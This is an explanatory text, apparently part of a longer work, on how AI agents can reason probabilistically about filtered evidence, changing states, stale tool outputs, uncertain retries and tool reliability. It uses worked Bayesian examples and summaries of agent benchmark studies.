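Missing data can violate the condition too. Grünwald and Halpern describe a drug trial in which some patients drop out before the final blood-pressure measurement. Estimating the drug's effect from the remaining patients is valid if the dropouts would have responded similarly, but doctors in one actual study judged that they had responded very differently. The recorded data can't show whether the dropouts differed, because any distribution of reports is compatible with coarsening at random, as Gill, van der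 Laan and Robins proved in 1997.

A log of tool calls has the same problem. The tool from the previous section fails to reply in 40% of outages and 2% of the time otherwise. If the server is down 5% of the time, an agent that uses only the answered calls would estimate 3.1%, even if every answer were correct. More calls would only make the agent more confident in the wrong figure, so it has to check some of the timeouts against another source, such as the access logs.

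The sophisticated space can be far too large to list, and the agent may not even know what belongs in it. In the Judy Benjamin problem, a lost soldier radios headquarters and hears that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Headquarters Company area. Before the call, she could hardly have listed everything headquarters might say, let alone the conditions under which it would say each one. Jeffrey's rule doesn't avoid the problem, because it gives the correct answer only under a stricter version of coarsening at random.

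### What a search result is worth

Suppose an agent gives a claim a probability of 0.5, and ten web pages discuss the claim. Each page supports it with probability 0.7 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false, independently of the others. (Pages that copy each other would provide less evidence.) If the agent reads one random page and it supports the claim, the likelihood ratio is 7/3 and the posterior is 0.70.

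Now suppose the search engine shows a supporting page whenever one exists. The agent then sees one with probability 1 − 0.3¹⁰ (almost 1) if the claim is true and 1 − 0.7¹⁰ (about 0.97) if it is false. The ratio is only 1.03, so the same page raises the probability that the claim is true from 0.5 to about 0.51. The agent would have learned much more from finding no supporting page, which would have lowered that probability to about 0.0002.

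Showing more results helps, but less than it seems to. The next table compares pages drawn at random with pages from a search engine that lists all the supporting pages first. In each row, all the results the agent sees support the claim.

| Results shown | Posterior, pages drawn at random | Posterior, supporting pages first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
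| 10 | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |

The two columns agree in the last row because the agent has seen every page by then, so the order no longer matters. The first page that doesn't support the claim is also very informative. If the engine shows four pages that support the claim and then one that doesn't, the agent knows that only four of the ten support it, and the posterior is 0.16. If the same five pages were a random sample, the posterior would be 0.93.

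An agent can bias its own search results by wording a query to confirm a guess. Suppose it suspects that last night's update broke the website and searches for "update caused outage". The search engine will favour pages that contain those words, and many of them will blame an update. The agent should not treat these results as a random sample, because its own wording helped select them. A neutral query such as "causes of outage" is better, although the engine's ranking may still favour some explanations over others.

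The agent could also run a second query for evidence against its guess. But in the ten-page example, one supporting page from the first query and one opposing page from the second leave the probability at exactly 0.5, because both kinds of page are almost certain to exist whether or not the guess is right. The two searches become informative when one runs out of relevant pages before the other, so the agent should look at how many each query returns.

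### The clever arguer

Yudkowsky imagines a salesman trying to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. Boxes with diamonds are more likely to have a blue stamp, and the salesman truthfully points out that this box has one. The law forbids him to lie but doesn't require him to mention everything he knows. If he has enough signs to choose from, and the buyer updates on each statement without considering that he chose it, he can make the buyer believe whatever he wants.

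He also gives a simpler example with a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely at first. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. How likely is it that the coin favours heads? Yudkowsky answers that it could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report:

| How the speaker chose the flips | Probability that the coin favours heads |
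|---|---|
| Picked these three flips before seeing the results | 0.89 |
| Reports three heads whenever there are at least three | 0.59 |
| Reports every flip that came up heads | 0.06 |

In the last case, the seven flips that the speaker didn't mention were all tails, and they outweigh the three heads.

In the comments on the post, a reader suggested that the buyer should start with a low probability to compensate for the one-sided case to come. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying that the probability starts at 0.5 and rises with each point the salesman makes, because each one rules out the possibility that he had fewer. It then drops sharply when he stops, because his stopping rules out the possibility that he had more. Similarly, in the ten-page example, the probability is 0.86 after five supporting pages in a row. If the next result isn't supporting, exactly half the pages support the claim and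 the probability returns to 0.5.

The reason a list ends therefore matters. Another commenter pointed out that if lightning struck the salesman just as he began to speak, his silence would be almost no evidence about the diamond. A page-size limit or a dropped connection can cut off an agent's results in the same way. In the ten-page example, five supporting results are evidence for the claim if they come with a link to a sixth, but not if there are no more, even though the text of the results is the same.

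None of this justifies dismissing every selected report. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* warns against using the filter as an excuse to ignore unwelcome arguments, since selected evidence is still evidence. Someone who already knows the best arguments on their own side can't assume that the opponent is hiding more of them. But an agent hearing an argument for the first time, and from only one side, has reason to be wary. Yudkowsky considers two opposed arguers almost as good as one curious investigator when there are only two possible answers, as in a trial. A failing website usually has more than two possible causes, so a debate between two of them may never mention the real one.

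### Anticipating an honest source

So far the remedy has been to work out the protocol and condition on having been shown the report. Demski, in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, argues that this Bayesian treatment runs into mathematical trouble of its own, even with a source whose next statement is easy to predict. He considers a listener who hears a series of statements from a speaker, and claims that the listener cannot have all four of these properties:

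- **A rich hypothesis space.** The listener gives some probability to the speaker listing any set of statements that a computer program could list.
- **Belief in the speaker's honesty.** The listener is certain of *X* given that the speaker states *X*. The speaker may leave things out but never says anything false.
- **Minimal consistency.** The probabilities of *X* and "not *X*" never add up to more than 1.
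- **Computability.** A program can calculate the listener's probabilities.

The difficulty comes from statements the speaker has not yet made. If an honest speaker will state *X* tomorrow with probability 0.8, then *X* must be at least 80% likely today. To assign a probability to *X* now, the listener must account for everything the speaker might ever say.

To turn this into a contradiction, suppose the speaker is a program that prints every theorem of arithmetic. The listener starts by giving this exact sequence a probability above zero. As the predicted statements arrive, the listener rules out rival hypotheses and eventually becomes more than 50% sure that the sequence will continue forever. Every theorem, including those not yet printed, then has a probability above 1/2 of eventually being printed and, since the speaker is honest, of being true. By consistency, every statement that arithmetic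 refutes has a probability below 1/2. A program could therefore calculate the listener's probabilities and use them to separate all the theorems from all the refutable statements. Logicians have proved that no program can do this.

Demski labels the result a theorem or conjecture and sketches an argument for it without a full proof. For example, the argument assumes that the listener's probabilities for what the speaker says and for what is true fit together properly, which minimal consistency alone doesn't guarantee.

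The proof needs far less than certainty about what the listener hears, so it still applies if no source is perfectly honest. If the listener trusts each statement at 90%, it only has to wait until it is, say, 95% sure that the sequence will continue, and every theorem will again have a probability above 1/2. A listener with less trust overall may still consider it possible that the speaker is honest, but its beliefs conditional on that possibility would face the same contradiction. To avoid this, it would have to rule out a perfectly honest source entirely, which seems a serious drawback for an agent whose tools may include a correct theorem prover.

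In practice, an agent has to give up one of the other properties or accept an approximation. The argument counts against the idea that an agent could handle every source perfectly if it knew how the source worked. It doesn't rule out good approximations, and the problem doesn't arise in the ten-page example if the search engine uses a simple, known ranking rule.

### Reports of calculations

Demski connects his argument to logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what an agent already knows. Standard probability theory can't represent this uncertainty because it assumes an ideal reasoner that gives every theorem a probability of 1. Such a reasoner could never learn anything from a calculator, but a real agent does learn something when it asks one for 4,817 × 3,209, even though the rules of arithmetic already determine the answer.

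An agent might need to estimate the probability that 1,000,003 is prime. About 7% of numbers that size are prime, so 0.07 is a reasonable prior. The last digit rules out division by 2 or 5, which raises the probability to 0.18. The digits add up to 4, so the number isn't divisible by 3 either, which raises it to 0.27. If the agent then runs a primality test that is wrong 1% of the time for both primes and composites, and the test returns "prime", the likelihood ratio is 99 and the posterior is 0.97.

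An agent can use an ordinary Bayesian calculation here once it has a probability for the mathematical fact, but it still needs a way to choose that probability. Logical induction, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true, and a large collection of simple programs trade these shares while a theorem prover releases more and more proved statements. The method sets prices so that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If traders could profit from noticing that about one in fourteen numbers of a certain kind is prime, the price of a share in "this number is prime" has to move to about 0.07 for such numbers before anyone has tested them.

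When the prover releases a theorem, the theorem enters the market as a plain fact, and its price must approach 1. The method doesn't account for how likely the prover was to release that theorem rather than another. Its long-run guarantees hold for any order of release as long as every theorem eventually appears, although an awkward order may distort prices in the meantime. Logical induction also lacks one of Demski's four properties, since its prices can contradict each other at any time and become consistent only in the limit. It is far too slow for practical use and is mainly valuable for showing that sensible beliefs about unfinished calculations are possible.

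If the calculator might be faulty, its answer is only evidence, and the agent can treat the question as settled only after checking a proof.

### When the protocol is unknown

An agent often doesn't know how a source chose what to show. *Robust Probability Updating* (van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2015) proposes a rule for this case and illustrates it with a die. Someone rolls the die and truthfully says that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4}. The only other message they could have given was {3, 4, 5, 6}. Naive conditioning gives 3 a probability of 1/4. But if the speaker chooses by coin toss whenever both messages are true, then in 6,000 rolls they will say {1, 2, 3, 4} about 3,000 times, and the result will be 3 in about 500 of those, so the correct probability is 1/6.

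If the listener doesn't know about the coin, van Ommen and colleagues recommend planning for the worst case. They model the update as a game in which a quizmaster picks messages to make the listener's predictions as bad as possible, and the listener picks probabilities to limit how bad they get. For the die, the best choice is 1/3 each for 1 and 2, and 1/6 each for 3 and 4. This protects the listener both from a speaker who says {1, 2, 3, 4} whenever they can and from one who avoids it whenever they can. In Monty Hall, the rule gives the contestant's door 1/3 and the other closed door 2/3, the same as when the host chooses at random between two goat doors.

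These solutions satisfy a condition that van Ommen and colleagues call reverse coarsening at random. Ordinary coarsening at random requires a message to be equally likely in every state where it is true. If the speaker uses all the messages, the reverse condition requires a state to be equally likely after every message that allows it. For example, the number 3 has probability 1/6 whichever message the speaker gives.

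A drawback is that the best answer can depend on how the listener's predictions are scored. Suppose one of the doors in Monty Hall is split into two half-size doors, each with a 1/6 chance of hiding the car, and the host opens either both of these or door 1. When he opens the pair, door 2 should get a probability of 0.33 under logarithmic scoring, which penalises the listener by the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it should get 0.38. It is odd for a belief about where the car is to depend on the scoring rule. For a wide range of scoring rules, the best answer is the same if every message leaves only two possibilities, or if every message rules out exactly one.

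Assuming the worst case may also be too pessimistic. Van Ommen and colleagues acknowledge that a newspaper may want to sell copies and a company may want to look good, but few sources try to be as uninformative as possible. They leave open how much a listener loses by assuming the worst when the source isn't adversarial. Their method requires that every message be true and that the listener know every possible message, which makes it hard to apply to a search engine or to a status tool with false alarms.

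An agent with some idea of which protocols are likely can average over them instead. In the ten-page example, suppose the agent thinks the engine is equally likely to show a random page or to put supporting pages first. A supporting result then has probability 0.85 if the claim is true and about 0.64 if it is false, which gives a posterior of 0.57. The agent should average the likelihoods rather than the two posteriors of 0.70 and 0.51, because a supporting page is also evidence about the protocol.

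The agent can also test the protocol directly by searching for support for a similar claim that it knows to be false. A random page would support that claim 30% of the time, while an engine that puts supporting pages first would return one 97% of the time. If the search returns a supporting page, the probability that the engine puts such pages first rises from 0.5 to 0.76. A supporting page for the original claim would then raise that claim's probability from 0.5 to only 0.53.

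## Following a state that changes between readings

The calculations so far treated the server's condition as fixed while the agent gathered evidence. But a server can fail a minute after a tool returns "up", so the agent also has to account for possible changes since its last reading.

Suppose that each minute, a working server fails with probability 0.005 and a server that is down recovers with probability 0.095. In the long run, the server is down 0.005/(0.005 + 0.095) = 5% of the time. This is the same prior as before, but the agent now also knows how quickly the server's state changes.

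### Predict and update

The standard method for following a changing state is the Bayes filter, an algorithm that alternates between two steps. It keeps a belief state *b*, which gives each possible state *s* a probability *b*(*s*). Let *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) be the probability that the world moves from *s* to *s′* when the agent takes action *a*, and let *O*(*s′*, *a*, *o*) be the probability that the agent then observes *o*. The predict step moves the belief forward in time:

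$$\bar b(s') = \sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)$$

The update step then takes account of the observation:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\bar b(s')}{\sum_x O(x,a,o)\,\bar b(x)}$$

The update step is Bayes' theorem again, with the predicted belief as the prior. The predict step is new. If the probability of an outage is *p* now, then a minute later it is 0.905*p* + 0.005(1 − *p*), or 0.005 + 0.9*p*. The gap between the agent's belief and the long-run rate of 0.05 shrinks by a tenth each minute, so after *n* minutes without a reading the probability is 0.05 + (*p* − 0.05) × 0.9ⁿ.

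| Minutes since the reading | Probability of an outage after "up" | After "down" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.034 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 0.048 | 0.06 |

After half an hour, the agent knows hardly more than it did before the call.

An "up" reading weakens as evidence faster than a "down" reading. A fresh "up" divides the odds of an outage by 18, but a ten-minute-old "up" divides them by only 1.5. A "down" multiplies the odds by 9.5 when fresh and by 3.3 after ten minutes. A fresh "up" is strong evidence because the tool rarely misses an outage, but the reading can't reflect an outage that begins later. If the server is down now, there is a 62% chance that it was working ten minutes ago.

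The long-run outage rate doesn't determine how fast a reading goes out of date. If both probabilities were ten times smaller, the server would still be down 5% of the time, but ten minutes after an "up" reading, the probability that it was down would be only 0.007.

Some outputs are already old when they arrive. If a status page refreshes every ten minutes, the agent should apply the likelihood ratio to its belief about the state at the time of measurement, then predict forward to the present. A "down" on a page that is ten minutes old therefore supports a probability of 0.15, not 0.33. To make this correction, the agent needs to know when the tool took the measurement.

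Elapsed time also changes how useful a second reading is. If the tool's errors are independent, two "down" readings a minute apart raise the probability of an outage to 0.81, while two taken ten minutes apart raise it to only 0.62, because the server may have recovered in between.

### What the agent has to carry forward

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) uses the Bayes filter to help an agent choose actions under uncertainty. It models the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, which has six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the transition function *T*, a reward for each action in each state, a set of observations, and the observation function *O*. The agent never sees the state. It tries to maximise its expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less. One component of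 the agent runs the Bayes filter, and another, the policy, maps the resulting belief state to an action.

The belief state is all that such an agent needs to keep. If the agent has computed it properly, details of past actions and observations add no information about the current state. The agent could delete its log of status calls and keep only the probability of an outage. But keeping only the most probable state isn't enough. "Working" is the most probable state whether the probability of an outage is 0.003 or 0.33, and an agent about to start an important upload may want to check again in the second case.

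Kaelbling and colleagues show how much a filter can extract from poor observations. A robot is in a corridor of four squares, with a goal on the third. It can recognise the goal, but the other three squares look identical. When it tries to move east, it succeeds 90% of the time and goes west otherwise, staying put if there is a wall in the way. At first, it is equally likely to be on any of the three ordinary squares. It moves east twice and doesn't see the goal either time:

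| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Goal | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After one move east | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| After two moves east | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

The robot has received the same uninformative view each time, but it now has good reason to think it is at the eastern end. A move east from square 2 would probably have taken it to the goal, so not seeing the goal is evidence that it was not in square 2 before the move.

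The model does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since most do some of both. For example, if restarting the server fixes 80% of outages and does no harm to a working server, the predict step alone lowers the probability of an outage from 0.33 to 0.07. The agent should make this update before it calls the status tool again, because the old "down" reading describes the server before the restart.

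Deleting the log is safe only if the agent's model is correct and its states include everything that affects later readings. If the tool may be broken for the whole day, or its reliability changes over time, the states must also include the tool's condition. A language-model agent usually carries forward written notes instead of a full distribution. Those notes should at least include the time of each reading, because without it the agent can't judge whether "the server is up" is still likely to be true.

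### Whether language-model agents allow for elapsed time

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether language models call a tool again when enough time has passed. They wrote 76 scenarios, from archives that hardly change to stock prices that change within seconds, and used them to generate 1,864 conversations. Each conversation ends with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier tool output. They made three versions of each conversation, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question, and asked at least five people per version whether the agent should answer directly or call the tool again. They kept the 3,016 versions on which people had a clear preference.

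Their score averages how often a model calls the tool when people wanted a call and how often it refrains when they didn't. Guessing scores 50%. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%, which is unsurprising because the models had no information about how long the gap was. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. For most models, the timestamps increased tool calls both when people wanted them and when they didn't. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, so they may have used the number of messages as a rough substitute for elapsed time.

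A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time made little difference. Detailed rules with examples helped some reasoning models, such as o3, and further training on part of the data greatly improved the small open models that received it. The study measures agreement with human preferences, and people may be wrong about how fast something changes. The models it tested are also old by now.

Newer agents are often good at finding out the time but can still fail to use it. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, gave five models notes about an appointment, such as a health check, along with advice on preparing for it. The user then returned after the date had passed and asked how to plan the evening. When the prompt omitted the date, the four models with visible reasoning called a clock tool in 157 of 168 responses. But in 116 of 346 responses written after the appointment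 date, the model wrote in its reasoning that the date had passed, yet still treated the appointment as upcoming in its answer.

This mismatch appeared in 58 of 87 responses from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and in none of 84 from its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Adding a note stating that the date had passed eliminated the error for every model. However, 54% of the responses to that note used words associated with completion, some of them hedged, although the notes gave no evidence that the user had attended. The predict step should replace "upcoming" with a probability for each of "attended", "missed" and "rescheduled", and not move straight to "attended".

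An agent also has to consider unscheduled changes. In *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026), a clinic's booking site shows the agent a session's location and then changes it without notice. Claude Opus 5 completed none of 16 bookings correctly with no further information, 2 with a reminder to check the location, which included a link to the original record, and 15 when the confirmation page showed the new location.

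Opus 5 did much better on an insurance task, where the limit on a payout changed after the agent had read it. It approved the right amount in all 10 cases even when the approval step didn't show the new limit. Claude Sonnet 5 got 1 of 10 right when the new limit wasn't shown and 9 of 10 when it was. Kadu and colleagues point out that the insurance instructions mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval, while the clinic instructions contained nothing similar, so the wording may have prompted Opus 5 to check again. The samples are small, with one run per case in each condition. Assuming that a clinic's address will stay the same for a few minutes is also not obviously irrational, but that doesn't explain why a direct reminder helped so little.

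Agents can hold on to outdated beliefs about the tools themselves. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) changes which commands work partway through a task and counts how often an agent tries one that has stopped working. Claude Sonnet 5 made 2.33 such attempts per task, and Gemini 3.5 Flash made 0.93. Giving agents a persistent memory lowered the count for Gemini 3.5 Flash but raised it for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2.38 to 2.76.

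### The Kalman filter

The sums in the Bayes filter run over a list of states, which isn't possible if the state is a continuous quantity such as a temperature. The Kalman filter, named after the engineer Rudolf Kálmán, avoids the list by representing the belief as a normal distribution (a bell curve). The agent carries forward only an estimate *x* and a variance *P*, which is the squared error it expects on average. When a reading *z* arrives from a sensor whose noise has variance *R*, the update is:

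$$K = \frac{P}{P+R} \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x + K(z - x) \qquad P_{\text{new}} = (1-K)\,P$$

*K* is the gain, the fraction of the way the estimate moves from its old value toward the reading. Suppose the agent estimates that the server room is at 20 degrees, with a variance of 4. A thermometer with a variance of 1 reads 22. The gain is 4/5, so the new estimate is 21.6, with a variance of 0.8. The reading gets four times the weight of the old estimate because its variance is a quarter as large.

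In the predict step, an agent that expects the temperature to stay about the same leaves the estimate at 21.6. It adds process noise to the variance to allow for changes between readings. With process noise of 1, the variance rises from 0.8 to 1.8.

A Kalman filter represents its estimate as a single bell curve, which is sometimes the wrong shape. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot that is almost certain it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. The filter would have to centre its estimate somewhere between the two, where the robot probably isn't.

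### Testing for surprise

Suppose the next reading is 30 degrees, which is 8.4 above the prediction. If the agent's model is correct, the gap between reading and prediction should have a variance of 1.8 + 1 = 2.8. The squared gap divided by this variance is 8.4²/2.8, or about 25. Under a correct model, this ratio stays below 3.84 for 95% of readings and reaches 25 only about once in two million. Either the model or the sensor is almost certainly wrong. The air conditioning may have failed, and the room is heating much faster than the agent assumed, or the thermometer may have produced a spike.

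The agent has to run this test separately because the filter's variance doesn't depend on how surprising the reading is. If the agent simply applies the update, the estimate jumps to 27 with a variance of 0.64, the same variance it would have had if the thermometer had read 21.6. Another reading or two will usually help tell the two explanations apart, since a spike soon ends and an overheated room stays hot.

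Passing the test is weaker evidence that everything is fine, because a thermometer that is stuck or drifting slowly can pass it indefinitely. If the thermometer gains 0.1 degrees with every reading, a filter with the same noise settings will lag behind it by about 0.16 degrees, a tenth of the standard deviation of its normal surprises. After 100 readings, the thermometer is off by 10 degrees and the estimate is off by nearly as much. The turbine-bolt model of Yujra Rivas and colleagues partly hid drift in the same way.

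### How a filter comes to ignore good readings

A filter can also fail by changing its estimate too little. If the agent sets the process noise to zero, it assumes that the room's temperature never changes. Every reading then reduces the variance, and nothing increases it. After 100 readings near 21.6 degrees, the variance is about 0.01 and the next reading has a weight of only 1%. If the room then warms to 26 degrees, ten accurate readings will move the estimate only to about 22.0. A filter with process noise of 1 would reach about 25.8 after three readings.

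Discarding surprising readings makes this worse. The first reading of 26 has a surprise ratio of about 19, so a filter that rejects anything above 3.84 discards it. Because the process noise is zero, the variance doesn't grow, and the filter keeps rejecting accurate readings for as long as the room stays warm. Some process noise prevents this. In the earlier example with process noise of 1, a filter that rejected the reading of 30 would become less certain at each step, and if the readings stayed at 30, it would accept the 17th.

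A long run of readings that differ from the agent's predictions in the same direction suggests that the agent has underestimated the process noise or that the sensor has developed a lasting fault. Increasing the noise estimate fixes only the first problem, so the agent should compare the sensor with another source before making that change.

The same thing can happen with the status tool. After ten "up" readings, one per minute, an agent that assumes the server never changes state would need 15 "down" readings in a row to consider an outage more likely than not. If it used the failure and recovery rates from the start of this section, it would need only three.

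### Replies to the agent's own actions

An agent that sends a payment changes the hidden state and then has to infer from the reply whether the change happened. Suppose 97% of payment requests execute, 2% of those lose their reply on the way back, and every request that fails also times out. The probability that the payment went through, given a timeout, is:

$$\frac{0.97 \times 0.02}{0.97 \times 0.02 + 0.03} \approx 0.39$$

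The timeout is strong evidence that the payment failed, with a likelihood ratio of 50, but the agent began with odds of 97 to 3 that it would succeed. After a timeout, the payment has therefore failed in 61% of cases and succeeded in 39%. If the agent always tries again, it will pay twice in the 39% of cases where the payment succeeded, and if it always gives up, it will leave the bill unpaid in the rest.

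Confirmations can be wrong too. If a third of the failed requests returned a success code instead of timing out, about 1% of the payments reported as successful would have failed. An agent that handles thousands of payments would need to check some of those payments against the account.

After a timeout, the obvious next step is to look up the payment. If the search finds nothing, and such searches miss 10% of payments that have gone through or are about to, the probability of 0.39 falls to 0.06. If the agent searches so soon that it would miss half of them, the probability falls only to 0.24. A "not found" result is therefore stronger evidence when the agent waits longer before searching, and an agent that knows how long payments take to appear can calculate how much stronger.

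### Checking before trying again

Mansoor and colleagues tested a program that wraps each tool call and performs this check automatically. It is meant for the four failures they describe: timeout after dispatch, delayed visibility, partial success and stale conflict. After an ambiguous reply, the wrapper waits, then runs a read-only check of whether the intended change is fully in place. The check returns true, false or unknown. The wrapper repeats the action only if the check returns false, using the same idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once.

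The experiment used one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated tasks. In one, it had to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and in the other it had to record an invoice. The researchers varied how often faults occurred, with timeouts in 5%, 20% or 35% of calls, and ran each combination 25 times with the wrapper and 25 times without it, for 300 runs in total. These are the shares of runs in which the agent repeated an action that should have happened once:

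| Fault level | Customer task, no wrapper | Customer task, wrapper | Invoice task, no wrapper | Invoice task, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Medium | 44% | 16% | 52% | 16% |
| High | 72% | 20% | 76% | 20% |

On the customer task at the high fault level, the wrapper also raised the success rate from 64% to 100%. The paper describes the reduction in duplicates as significant in every setting, but its results reach the usual 5% threshold in only four of the six. The comparison favours the wrapper because the other runs used a prompt with instructions to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys.

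A separate run on the customer task suggests that most of the benefit comes from checking. Agents that retried without checking succeeded about 58% of the time. Agents that checked but never retried succeeded about 80% of the time, and those with the full wrapper about 72%. The gap between the last two may be due to chance, but each retry creates another opportunity for a fault.

An agent can't always tell by checking whether a payment request has failed or is only delayed, however well it reasons. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves this by comparing two cases. In the first, the original request never executes, and in the second, it is still travelling through the network and will execute later. Until it does, every search returns the same result in both cases. An agent that always gets the bill paid in the first case must eventually send a second request. If the original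 request is slow enough, the agent will also send a second request in the second case and pay twice. This argument applies to any service that doesn't support idempotency keys and sets no limit on how late a request can execute.

Li also measured how much this matters by running nine models through 25,930 simulated episodes, with instructions that every action should happen exactly once. When a request had executed and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models created duplicates in just 0.5% of episodes, because they checked first. When the request was still on its way, they created duplicates in 56% of episodes. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending the request created a duplicate. Nearly all of them had waited for the delay listed in the search tool's documentation, which covers how long a completed action takes to appear, not how long a request takes to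 execute.

Agents sometimes did better with no lookup than with an unreliable one. In episodes with faults, they created duplicates about 30% of the time when they could look up what had happened, but only 13% of the time when the service offered no lookup. The strongest models treated an empty lookup result as proof that nothing had happened, whereas without a lookup they usually asked a human operator, who could see the true state.

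Waiting longer before checking works if the delay has a short, known limit. When requests executed after exactly 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking led to the correct result in 99% of episodes. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour did so in only 84%. Automatically attaching an idempotency key to every action led to the correct result in 94% of episodes and took a minute and a half on average. With a key, the agent doesn't need to know whether the first request went through, since a second request is harmless either way.

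The agent still has to use the right key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested this by showing models a "not found" result after a timeout, along with the valid key for the original request and a second, invalid key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt labeled the invalid one "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time.

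Liu and colleagues judge each decision against all three states that fit a "not found" result: the request failed, it is still running, or it finished but doesn't yet appear in the search. Retrying without a valid key creates a duplicate in the last two. They count such a retry as unjustified even if the request turns out to have failed, because the agent couldn't have known that when it acted.

Li's simulated network sometimes delivered a request twice and returned an ordinary success message, so nothing prompted the agent to check for a duplicate. The strongest models ended up with a duplicate in 74% of these episodes. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of all episodes in which they had duplicated an action. A second agent that reads "payment completed" in such a report therefore shouldn't take it as evidence that the customer paid only once.

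## Estimating how reliable a source is

In the running example, the agent knows that its status tool returns "down" in 95% of outages and 10% of the time otherwise. With a real tool, it has to estimate those rates. This is easiest when the agent can later find out the true state.

Suppose the agent uses old access logs to work out the server's true state for 120 past calls. The tool returned "down" in 19 of the 20 outages and in 10 of the other 100 calls. These shares match the rates above, but 20 outages is a small sample. A tool with a true hit rate of 85% would still catch at least 19 of them about one time in six.

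A beta distribution represents this uncertainty. It gives a probability density to every possible value *x* of an unknown rate, and two numbers, *a* and *b*, set its shape:

$$p(x) \propto x^{a-1}(1-x)^{b-1} \qquad\qquad \text{mean} = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

The agent can represent its estimate of each rate as a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. It starts from *a* = *b* = 1, which treats all rates as equally likely, then adds 1 to *a* each time the tool returns "down" and 1 to *b* each time it returns "up". If the tool returned "down" in 19 of 20 outages, the hit rate has a mean of 20/22, or 0.91, and lies between 0.76 and 0.99 with 95% probability. If the tool also returned "down" in 10 of 100 cases without an outage, the false-alarm rate has a mean of 11/102, or 0.11. A single "down" then raises the probability of an outage from 0.05 to 0.31, slightly less than the 0.33 that the agent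 would calculate from the raw shares, 19/20 and 10/100.

The difference is much larger for a tool with a short, perfect record. If a new tool has been right in 20 outages and in 20 calls while the server was working, its raw false-alarm rate is zero, so an agent using that rate would take the next "down" as proof. The beta distribution gives a hit rate of 21/22 and a false-alarm rate of 1/22, so the likelihood ratio is 21 and the probability of an outage rises to only 0.53. The probability would rise above 0.9 only if the tool had made about 200 calls without a false alarm while the server was working. The starting values of *a* and *b* also matter more when the record is short, so an agent should base them on how similar tools perform, if it knows.

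The agent also has to choose carefully which outputs to check. If it investigates only alarms, it will learn that about one in three is real but not how many outages the tool missed.

### Why one accuracy figure misleads

An agent that ranked its tools by overall accuracy would choose a broken tool that always returns "up" over the status tool. The broken tool is right in 95% of calls because the server is usually working, while the status tool is right in about 90%. But the broken tool's output has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gives the agent no information about whether the server is working.

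Separate hit and false-alarm rates fix this problem, but they can still mislead when errors cluster in certain conditions. Suppose network congestion causes most of the tool's false alarms. Its false-alarm rate is 42% during busy hours, which make up a fifth of the time, and 2% during quiet hours, so the average is still 10%. If outages are equally common at all hours, the probability that a "down" result means an outage is 0.11 during busy hours and 0.71 during quiet hours. The agent estimates 0.33 at all hours because it uses the average rate.

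Keeping a separate record for each condition solves this but leaves fewer cases in each record. The 20 outages in the logs might include only four from busy hours. A sensible compromise is to split the record only where the agent has a reason to expect a difference and enough cases to measure it.

### A tool that may be stuck

Checked outcomes often arrive too late to help the agent interpret its current output. When they do, the agent has to infer the server's state and the tool's condition together.

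Let the status tool be stuck on "down" with probability 0.1. A stuck tool returns "down" on every call, and a working one has the usual error rates. There are four combinations of server and tool, and each "down" multiplies the weight of a combination by the probability of that output:

| Server | Tool | Weight at the start | Factor for each "down" | Weight after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Works | 0.045 | 0.95 | 0.0386 |
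| Down | Stuck | 0.005 | 1 | 0.005 |
| Working | Works | 0.855 | 0.10 | 0.0009 |
| Working | Stuck | 0.095 | 1 | 0.095 |

Dividing each weight by the total gives the probabilities. For the next table, we assume that the server's state doesn't change between calls and that a working tool's errors are independent. The last column is for an agent that ignores the possibility that the tool is stuck.

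| "Down" outputs in a row | Probability of an outage | Probability that the tool works | Outage, ignoring the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.21 | over 0.999 |

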